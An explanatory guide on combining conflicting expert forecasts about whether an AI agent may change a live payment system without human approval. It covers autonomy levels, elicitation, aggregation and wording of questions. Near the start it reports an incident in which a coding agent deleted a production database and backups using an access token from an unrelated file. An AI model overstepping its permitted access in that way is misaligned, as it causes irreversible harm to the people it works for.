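# Combining conflicting expert judgments on when AI may act without human approval

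## What is being decided, and why informed people disagree

An AI agent is a software system that contains one or more AI models and uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Any organization that deploys one has to decide which actions it may take without a person approving them first. Organizations and regulators can seldom decide this from past failures, because the system or the task is new, so they ask people with relevant knowledge, who often disagree. Elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining these people's judgments, usually as probabilities or ranges. Aggregation is any rule or procedure that combines several judgments into one result.

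An incident from April 2026 illustrates what the experts have to estimate. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies. The agent had a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from an unrelated file. Thirty hours later, the founder, Jeremy Crane, was still restoring service.

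The following sections use an invented example. A company must decide whether a software agent may change its live payment system unattended for 90 days. The benefit is worth $100,000, and a serious incident would cost $2 million. The company's tolerable limit, meaning the highest probability of a stated harm at which it will grant permission, is therefore 5% ($100,000 divided by $2 million). Six experts put the probability of a serious incident at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, a sixtyfold range.

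### What it means for an agent to act alone

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. The paper's scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The last column applies the scale to the payment system.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the company's case |
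|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | An engineer writes each change and the agent suggests code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time | Engineer and agent divide the changes between them |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts | The agent writes the changes and asks the engineer what matters most |
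| 4 | Approver | Steps in only to clear blockers, supply credentials or sign off consequential actions | The agent prepares a change and the engineer accepts or rejects it |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent makes the change and the engineer can only watch or shut it down |

On this scale, the company is considering a move from level 4 to level 5. A milder option is to keep a level 4 agent but remove payment changes from the list of actions that need a signature. The agent would still come back to a person when it got stuck. An expert who is picturing the milder option may well give a lower probability than one who is picturing level 5, and the two would seem to disagree only because they had imagined different arrangements.

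Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the tools available. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The PocketOS deletion seems to have resulted from too much agency at least as much as from too much autonomy, since a token in an unrelated file gave the agent access its task did not require. The question of whether an agent may act alone is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the agent can access.

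It follows that a good benchmark score does not answer the company's question. Neither does a bad incident elsewhere, unless the arrangement was similar.

The design decision may not hold once people start using the product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with its models, including sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, which suggests that many had switched from approving each step to watching and intervening. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly produce the autonomy seen in practice. The data come from a single provider and the Claude Code sessions are overwhelmingly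 software work, but that is also the company's situation. A level 4 permission can drift towards level 5 without anyone deciding that it should. Feng and colleagues also worry that, at level 4 itself, disengaged users will approve whatever appears in front of them.

Some frameworks already tie safeguards to these levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles and calls for more rigorous governance as autonomy rises. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much governance the company needs.

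### Two questions in one

Deciding whether the AI may act alone involves two questions. The first is how likely a serious incident is if nobody approves the changes. The second is what likelihood is acceptable, given what the company gains and who would suffer. Evidence can help answer the first question. It can also inform the second by showing how bad an incident would be, but it can't determine how much danger to accept for $100,000.

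Ordinary language obscures the difference between the two questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of the word "risk", among them an unwanted event, the probability of that event, and the probability multiplied by a measure of severity. An expert who tells the company that "the risk is low" may mean that an incident is improbable, or that incidents are quite probable but would be cheap to repair. The expert may also mean "I would go ahead", which answers both questions at once.

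The standard of proof for believing something need not match the standard for acting on it. It would be "a strange coincidence" if they always matched, according to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which gives an example. Suppose engineers do not know whether an aircraft engine has a serious defect. The evidence for a defect may be far too weak for a scientific journal but strong enough to justify delaying the flight, because flying with a bad engine is so much worse than delaying a good one. In the company's case, an engineer can say without contradiction that nobody has shown the agent to be dangerous and that it should not have the permission.

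Critics have long complained that risk assessments contain hidden values, mostly ones that lead people to accept too much risk. Hidden values can also lead people to accept too little. An expert who dreads an outage may put its probability at 10% when the evidence suggests 4%, as a way of voting against letting the AI act without approval. The company then treats a partial preference as a forecast. When it compares that number with its risk limit, it counts the aversion to outages twice, once in the estimate and once in the limit.

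### Empirical and normative disagreement

An empirical disagreement is about what is or will be true, and evidence could settle it. One expert thinks the payment system's automatic tests would catch nearly every bad change, and another thinks they would miss one in five. The company could check by running the tests on deliberately broken changes and counting how many they catch.

A normative disagreement is about what matters, how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. For example, two directors agree that the probability is 4%. One would grant the permission because 4% is under the limit. The other would refuse because the merchants whose payments fail have not agreed to the risk and gain nothing from it. More testing will not change either director's mind.

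People often disagree about who bears the risk. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who work with AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. They point out that the person using the system may not have chosen its autonomy level, may not benefit from it, and may not be formally responsible for what it does. The bankers in their sample, for example, had to explain an automated underwriting system's loan decisions to customers. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show why a person who will have to answer for an agent might set a lower limit on its autonomy than the person who buys it, even when both have the same facts.

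Most real disputes mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values, and separating them takes some work. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a set of language models to break down arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into five sorts of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. On whether AI threatens human existence, the two camps differed mainly in forecasts and causal beliefs. Values and definitions played a larger part in the dispute over AI companionship. One guest cited measured reductions in loneliness, and another did not contest the measurements but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good in question. On jobs, the speakers agreed that AI will eliminate some, but disagreed about two causal questions (whether the gains will concentrate, and whether displacement corrects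 itself without policy) and two evaluative ones.

Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42.5% of evaluative premises and 39.7% of definitional premises unstated, compared with about 9% of factual premises and 5% of forecasts. This is the most useful finding for anyone running an elicitation. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the speakers were podcast guests rather than a panel of engineers and the models had to infer the unstated premises. But it is plausible that people state their facts and assume that everyone shares their values and definitions, including, in the company's case, the definition of "serious incident".

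Background beliefs can also drive an empirical disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two outlooks, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who had never heard of basic terms from the safety literature worried less about catastrophe. The paper takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. That may be right, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who see little danger have little reason to read about it.

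### Workers and AI experts on 844 tasks

The largest body of evidence on how much human involvement people want from AI agents, and how much they think necessary, shows how hard it can be to interpret a gap between two groups. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of 844 computer-based tasks from 104 occupations, collected between January and May 2025. The ratings came from 1,500 workers, who judged tasks from their own occupation, and 52 AI researchers and practitioners, at least two of whom judged each task. Both groups used the five-point Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1, where the agent handles the task entirely on its own, through H3, where human and agent are equal partners, to H5, where the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

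The study used majority votes to assign each task one level from the workers and one from the experts. The levels matched on 26.9% of tasks, compared with the 20% expected if both groups chose evenly at random among five levels. The workers wanted more human agency than the experts thought technically necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and less on about a quarter.

Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' ratings as the human involvement they want, and the experts' ratings as the involvement that current technology makes feasible. A gap between the two doesn't necessarily mean that the workers overrate their own importance or that the experts have never done the job. An accountant may rate a task H4 because she wants to stay in charge of it, while an expert rates it H2 because an agent could complete it with hardly any help, and both ratings can be correct.

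The questionnaire complicates this reading because it asked both groups about need. Workers had to say "how much of your collaboration would be needed to complete this task effectively". But the survey also prompted them to consider what they wanted. It first had them think about their enjoyment of the task and their fear of losing the job, and one of the reasons they could tick for wanting collaboration was that the task involves high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control". So a worker's H4 probably combines a forecast with a wish, in proportions nobody can recover. Some error is likely too, since workers may not know what current agents can do, as the study notes, and the experts agreed with one another only moderately (0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The experts' ratings also describe the agents of early 2025, and the feasible levels will have changed since.

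If workers rate a task H4 and experts rate it H2, the average is H3, which measures neither what workers want nor what the technology requires. An organization would do better to keep the two ratings separate and ask each group the question it is in a position to answer.

Later work on the same theme found differences that are even harder to call mistakes, because they concern preferences rather than facts. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits an AI system should have. The developers leaned towards polite, strict and imaginative systems, while the workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones.

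### Calibration and informativeness

For the empirical question, at least, one can check an expert's calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose an engineer gives each of fifty software changes a 10% chance of failure. The forecasts are well calibrated if five changes fail, but if twenty fail, the engineer is badly overconfident in the software. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) applies the same idea to ranges, with the example of an expert who states 25% intervals and is well calibrated if the true value falls inside them 25% of the time.

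Informativeness is how narrow an expert's stated ranges are. For example, two engineers might each estimate how many payments will fail next month, giving a range that should contain the true number nine times in ten. One says 200 to 300, and the other says 0 to 10,000. If 260 payments fail, both ranges contain the true number, but only the first helps the company plan. If 900 fail, the first range has misled the company. A narrow range is useful only if it is also calibrated, so methods for scoring experts use both measures together.

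A single answer doesn't reveal either quality. Suppose the company grants the permission and 90 days pass without an incident. The expert who said 30% gave that outcome a 70% chance, and the one who said 0.5% gave it a 99.5% chance, so the result gives little reason to trust one over the other. An incident would count much more strongly against the 0.5% estimate, but it would come too late to help with the decision. Some methods therefore use test questions whose true answers are known or will become known. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) describes the best-known version, in which the analyst checks whether the true values fall within each expert's stated ranges as often as the expert's probabilities imply, and how concentrated those ranges are. Test questions cannot score views about how much risk the merchants should carry.

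### Four ways to combine the answers

Equal weighting takes a simple average of the experts' probabilities. Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who score better on test questions, as in risk analyst Roger Cooke's Classical Model. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Methods that keep disagreement visible give the decision-maker the spread of answers, or the rival positions with their reasons, instead of a single figure. Three of the six answers are below the company's 5% limit, one is on it and two are above it, so the choice of method alone can determine whether the agent gets its permission.

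## Choosing whose judgment to collect

The choice of experts can determine the outcome too. The simple average of the company's six answers is 8.1%, which is above its 5% limit. Without the expert who said 30%, the average would have been 3.7% and the agent would have been given permission. An organization should therefore decide whom to ask, and why, before it sees any answers.

### Five groups and what each can judge

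No single group knows everything the company needs to know. The table lists five candidate groups, what each can judge best in the payment case, and what each may want from the answer.

| Who | What they can judge best | What they may want |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specialists, who build or study AI agents | How the agent fails, how often and under what conditions | A sale, a bonus or a launch, or vindication of a warning they have already given in public |
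| Specialists in the field where the agent will act, here payment engineers | Which changes are dangerous, what the tests catch and how far a fault would spread | To protect their system, their budget or their role |
| Trained forecasters | How often comparable things have happened, and what probability mixed evidence supports | A good forecasting score; they have little stake in the permission |
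| The staff who will supervise the agent | How closely anyone will watch it, and how fast they could notice and reverse a mistake | Fewer tedious approvals, a secure job, or no share of the blame |
| The people its errors would hurt, here merchants and their customers | What an outage would cost them and what risk they would accept | To avoid a risk that pays them nothing |

The merchants don't know how often the agent will break a database, but they can tell the company that a failed payment run on the last Friday of the month would cost them far more than one on a quiet Tuesday. The company needs that information to define a "serious incident" and set its limit. The workers in Shao and colleagues' study, who often wanted more human agency than the experts thought necessary, also had knowledge that the experts lacked.

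The staff who supervise the agent are easy to overlook, but they may know a fact that the whole estimate depends on. For example, an AI specialist may assume that someone reads the agent's log within minutes of a change, while the person on the night shift knows that nobody opens it before nine.

Trained forecasters usually have no inside knowledge, so their usefulness depends on what the company shows them. The best known are the "superforecasters", whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines as people who finished a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament in the top 2% for accuracy, or who later excelled on a public forecasting site.

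### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute summarized the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

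Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

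Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Three of the questions were about AI scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading benchmarks, and a fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. But both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen, which they expected to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

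The experts' forecasts were better than the superforecasters' on these four questions, but that doesn't establish which group is better calibrated, because the questions were closely related. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of roughly 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models lies behind all four, so the result is closer to one big miss than to four separate ones.

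### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should eventually provide better evidence, because the same people answer new questions every month and the institute can score their answers as events unfold. The surveys began in June 2025, and the first results came out that November. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

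The accuracy results so far cover only a few questions, and on most of them the panel predicted too little progress. In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the score had reached 94% by September 2026. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a benchmark of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this was five problems out of fifteen, so the exact score deserves little weight.

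The spring 2026 survey had a similar result. It asked how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a new model was measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

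Todd's comparison of forecasts from LEAP and several other sources found that experts underestimated the pace of AI progress, and that superforecasters and the public underestimated it more. The leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly. Todd is a member of the panel and chose which questions to compare, so this is one informed participant's assessment, not a systematic score. An important exception is that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The ranking may also be changing. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's forecast.

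An expert's knowledge of what agents can do may be out of date within months. The company should therefore show everyone on the panel recent test results for the actual agent before they answer, and record the date of every estimate.

### From forecasting AI to forecasting harm

A record of underestimating AI progress does not show that someone underestimates the danger from AI. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, but its owner may also give it more access because it is more capable, so that each mistake does more damage. The company therefore can't apply a simple correction, such as doubling every expert's probability of harm because experts underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks.

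Forecasts of harm are also harder to score. Many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which is one reason the no-change rule did so well. The company's question concerns unlikely events too, so someone who answers "no incident" for every agent in every quarter will have an excellent record until the first incident.

Skill may not carry over from one kind of question to another, either. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of long-run catastrophe. This finding matters more for forecasts about 2100 than for a 90-day permission, but it is still a reason to test people on questions that resemble the one they will judge.

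*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the LEAP panel's mid-2026 estimates of the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The medians were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The superforecasters had mostly expected less progress than the experts but gave a higher probability of such an event, and nobody can say yet which group is right.

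Some scored forecasts address a question closer to danger. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who predicted, among other things, whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, though the median forecaster had given that only a 30% chance. These ratings describe what a model could help someone do, so a rating can rise without anyone being hurt.

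The choice of group can affect judgments about harm even more than judgments about capability. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity, all the worried participants were domain experts and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

### Seniority and citations

Organizations tend to invite the most eminent people they can get. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts held fundamentally different views of how the cold war was going. They could not all be right, so credentials alone could not identify the ones who were.

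Murphy and colleagues chose prominent people for LEAP, including some of the most cited AI scientists, because policymakers are most likely to consult them. That makes sense for finding out what policymakers will hear, but prominence does not guarantee good calibration, and the panel's early record on benchmarks is poor.

A record of publishing in AI doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey were mostly junior, but their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

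The comparison isn't clean, because the junior group was looking only one year ahead. A proper test would compare each person's rank with their own accuracy. Rank could still plausibly be a weak guide, because researchers earn citations for results that others find useful, and hardly anyone checks how often the things they called 10% likely came true. Senior people may also be further from the work. The engineer who reviewed the agent's last hundred changes probably knows more about its mistakes than the head of the department.

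The public scored poorly in the tournament, so knowledge does matter. The company should require its experts to know the agent or the payment system, but beyond that give little weight to titles.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are now plausible members of an expert panel. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

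These systems have proved themselves on more ordinary questions than the company's, which is conditional: if the company grants the permission, how likely is an incident? *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. An AI forecaster also has no information about the company's payment system beyond what someone gives it, and if it runs on the same model as the agent, it may miss the same problems the agent does. It could still provide a cheap extra estimate, particularly of how often similar deployments have failed.

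### How many people, and how different

Adding more people makes the combined judgment more accurate, up to a point. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Averages and medians work because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel.

Errors that people share do not cancel. Suppose that every expert's error has the same typical size, *s*, and that the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The typical error of the average of *n* experts is then

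*s* × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*].

The table gives the typical error of the average as a percentage of one expert's typical error.

| Number of experts | Unrelated errors (*r* = 0) | Some shared error (*r* = 0.3) | Much shared error (*r* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 58% | 73% | 86% |
| 6 | 41% | 65% | 82% |
| 12 | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| 24 | 20% | 57% | 79% |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, going from six experts to twelve reduces the error of their average from 65% to 60% of a single expert's error, and even a thousand experts would only reduce it to 55%. Choosing six experts whose errors are less alike helps more. If the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the error falls from 82% to 65%. The company cannot know in advance how correlated its experts' errors will be. But once it has six or so people, adding someone with different evidence will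 probably help more than adding several others who have read the same documents.

Experts often share evidence because of how organizers recruit them. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe an OECD project that surveyed computer scientists about what AI could do. To go beyond their core group of 10 to 15 experts, the organizers selected about 170 more to contact, 119 of whom the core group had recommended. Recommendations are an efficient way to find qualified people, but people tend to recommend colleagues whose work they know, and those colleagues have often read the same papers and picked up the same assumptions.

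Choosing experts with different job titles is not enough to prevent this. The institute compared the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not far above what chance would produce. The experts did disagree, though, and Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in their forecasts to differences between individuals. The company would do better to ask each candidate what evidence they would rely on. If five of the six would rely on the vendor's test report, a mistake in that report will affect five answers. A colleague who has read the incident logs, or an engineer from another firm that runs a similar agent, would add more than another reader of the report.

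Adding weak forecasters can make a group worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting systems with ten professional human forecasters. The ten best systems together came within 0.26 points per question of the professionals, a difference that was not significant. A team of all 274 systems trailed by 12.08 points. This result may not apply to people, and a company has far fewer scored forecasts from its engineers than Wilson had from these systems. Still, it is a good reason not to send the question to the whole engineering department and average the answers.

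The method also limits the size of the panel. Baret and colleagues recommend discussion-based methods for small groups and note that mathematical averaging can handle large ones. They add that people from different disciplines may need a facilitator to get past differences in knowledge and vocabulary. For a decision the size of the company's, a panel of six to twelve people seems reasonable.

### Who volunteers, and who has a stake

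An open invitation attracts people who already care about the answer. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters came mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. These views did not ruin their benchmark forecasts, and those who expected such machines sooner did about as well as those who expected them later. But on a question about harm, an open invitation could raise the estimate by attracting worried people or lower it by attracting enthusiasts.

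*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias among the standard weaknesses of expert surveys. The company can reduce it by listing the roles it needs, inviting particular people to fill them, and recording who declined. If the engineers who distrust the agent are all too busy to take part, the decision-maker should know that.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with because they often come with knowledge. The people who know the agent best may work for the firm that sells it. In Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies, who gain from excitement about AI, came closer than the independent experts. The institute also did not find that LEAP's industry group was systematically more optimistic about AI progress than the other professions. But only 20 of the group's 76 members worked for one of five leading AI companies, and none of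 these questions were about failures of the forecasters' own products. A vendor's engineer who puts the chance of an incident at 0.5% has a more direct conflict of interest than a researcher forecasting next year's benchmark scores.

Excluding everyone with an interest would therefore be too great a loss. A better rule is to have all experts disclose their interests before they answer, and to give the disclosures to the decision-maker with the estimates. Each expert should say who employs them, whether they would profit from the agent's success, what they have said publicly about the agent, and whether they would be blamed if it failed. Blame matters as much as money, since an engineer who will be on call for 90 nights has a reason to give an estimate of 30%.

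The company can then check how far the result depends on any one person. Removing the expert who said 0.5% raises the average from 8.1% to 9.6%, which leaves the answer at no, but removing the expert who said 30% changes it to yes. The company should therefore examine the 30% estimate most closely, and find out what that expert stands to lose and what that expert has seen that the other five have not.

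If the company were starting again, it might ask eight people for the probability: two specialists who know the agent, at least one of them from outside the vendor; three payment engineers, one of whom has handled serious outages; two trained forecasters; and one of the staff who would supervise the agent. It would separately ask the merchants what an incident would cost them and how much risk they would accept, and leave their answers out of the average.

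## Writing the question and recording each expert's answer

The company needs a question about an event that will either happen or not, so that someone can later look up the right answer. "Is it safe to let the agent act alone?" has no answer that anyone could look up. It doesn't specify which version of the agent, what the agent may access or change, or what counts as unsafe, so six experts could answer it honestly while each picturing a different arrangement.

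### The wording of the question

The question should specify six things. The table shows how the company might specify each one, and what an expert might assume if the company left it out.

| Element | The company's wording | What an expert might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| System | The agent with the model and tools it has on 1 March 2027 | Next year's model, or the one in the vendor's demonstration |
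| Permissions | It may edit and release payment code and settings; it cannot reach backups, customer records or other systems' credentials | Access to everything, as at PocketOS |
| Safeguards | Automatic tests; a one-hour trial release to 2% of payments; automatic reversal if failures double; one engineer on call | An engineer who reads every log entry |
| Harmful event | A change by the agent makes at least 10% of payments fail for four hours or longer | Any bug at all, or only the loss of customers' money |
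| Period | 1 March to 29 May 2027 (90 days) | A year, or the agent's whole life |
| Conditions | The company grants the permission, the agent makes about 400 changes, and every safeguard stays in place | The company withdraws the permission after the first scare |

The question then reads: "If the company grants this permission, what is the probability that a change made by the agent between 1 March and 29 May 2027 will make at least 10% of payments fail for four hours or longer?" The rest of the table should appear on the same page.

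The event should be defined so that the outages it covers cost $2 million on average, because the company based its 5% limit on an incident of that cost. If the definition also included outages costing $200,000, the experts would rightly give higher probabilities, and the company would compare them with a limit meant for much costlier outages.

Conditions make a question easier to answer, but they can also hide risk. An estimate that assumes someone is on call doesn't cover a weekend when nobody is. If the company lets a safeguard lapse that the estimate assumed, the estimate no longer applies.

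The answers must be numbers. The experts who said 0.5% and 10% might both have written "unlikely", though the first figure is a tenth of the company's limit and the second is twice the limit. In 1961 a US military review gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, David Gray, the general behind the phrase, meant about 30% and came to believe that his imprecise language had contributed to the blunder, which numbers might have avoided. Vague words also protect the people who use them from being proved wrong, since almost any outcome is consistent with "unlikely".

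### A pilot in which two experts misread the question

Even specialists can misunderstand a numerical question. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. In the pilot's scenario, a cybercrime group has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now has to create and install malware. The experts estimated the group's chance of succeeding at this step with help from a language model.

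The researchers conveyed how capable the model was by showing the experts a task from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, and telling them to assume it was the hardest task the model could solve. They repeated the question for five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. As a baseline, they told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without a model, an estimate that came from professional forecasters in another study.

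The researchers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, nine took part and seven answered every question. In conversations after the workshop, the researchers confirmed that two of the seven had misread the question, so they excluded those two experts' answers, leaving five complete sets.

The average estimate was 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The experts disagreed widely, partly for reasons that rewording the question would not remove. They worked in two groups. One thought that a model able to solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals, many of whom have little technical skill. The other thought the model would add little, because real malware development is less tidy than the exercises.

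The wording of the question also caused some of the trouble. The experts asked how well the target was defended, how long the criminals had, how good they were at using language models, and whether the model could solve the task every time or had managed it only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were answering with slightly different assumptions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a later SaferAI paper, settled the last of these questions by defining the hardest task a model can solve as one that it solves more than nine times in ten, while it mostly fails at anything harder.

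A question can be ambiguous even after careful drafting. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but two questions still turned out to be ambiguous. The researchers discovered this only when the first answers varied widely. The company should try its question on two colleagues outside the panel and have them explain in their own words what they think it means. It should also plan for a second round of answers, in case the first exposes a misunderstanding.

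### Breaking the path to harm into steps

It is hard to think about 400 changes, a set of tests and a night shift all at once. The company can divide the path from the agent's first mistake to the outage into steps, and ask for the probability of each step given that the previous one has happened. The probabilities then multiply:

P(incident) = P(fault) × P(passes tests | fault) × P(survives trial | passes tests) × P(lasts four hours | survives trial)

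The vertical bar means "given that". The table shows how the experts who said 2% and 10% might have reached their answers.

| Step | Expert who said 2% | Expert who said 10% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the agent's changes has a fault that could cause a serious incident | 40% | 50% |
| If so, at least one such fault passes the automatic tests | 25% | 50% |
| If so, at least one survives the trial release without automatic reversal | 40% | 50% |
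| If so, at least one keeps payments failing for four hours | 50% | 80% |
| All four steps | 2% | 10% |

Comparing the steps shows why the two totals differ by a factor of five. The experts disagree most about the tests, which the company can check directly. Their next largest disagreement is about how quickly someone would correct a fault, and the company can ask the night shift about that.

Experts can easily overlook the word "if". Suppose the trial release misses only 10% of faults in general. It may still miss 40% of the faults that reach it, because those have already passed the tests and are the subtle ones. If the first expert had used 10% for this step instead of 40%, the total would have been 0.5% instead of 2%. The expert who said 0.5% may have made this mistake, but nobody could tell from the total alone.

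SaferAI uses the same arithmetic for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper models an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, and experts estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. If an attacker can use either of two independent methods, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), where *a* and *b* are each method's probability of success.

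The company needs that formula too, because an agent can cause an outage without releasing a faulty change. The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume directly, so tests of its code would not have stopped it. If the first expert puts the probability of such an outage at 1%, the total rises from 2% to about 3%. The company would also have to widen its definition of the harmful event to include actions other than changes to the payment system.

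Splitting a question into more steps doesn't always give a better estimate. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues argue that narrow steps are easier to estimate and show where more research or protection would help most. But they acknowledge that any list of steps will miss some routes to harm, which an expert estimating the overall probability might have allowed for implicitly. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, so that the combined figure describes no coherent scenario. The paper's rules are to split a step only until an expert can estimate it, leave out steps the harm doesn't require, and avoid counting the same failure twice. It is usually better not to split a step if data already exist for its outcome.

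Errors also multiply. An expert who overestimates each of four steps by a quarter gets an overall probability almost two and a half times too high. The company should therefore keep to four or five steps and also ask each expert for the overall probability directly. If someone's steps multiply to 2% but their direct answer is 10%, it is worth asking why, because they may have in mind a route that the list misses, or they may not have thought through what their own numbers imply.

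### Three answer formats

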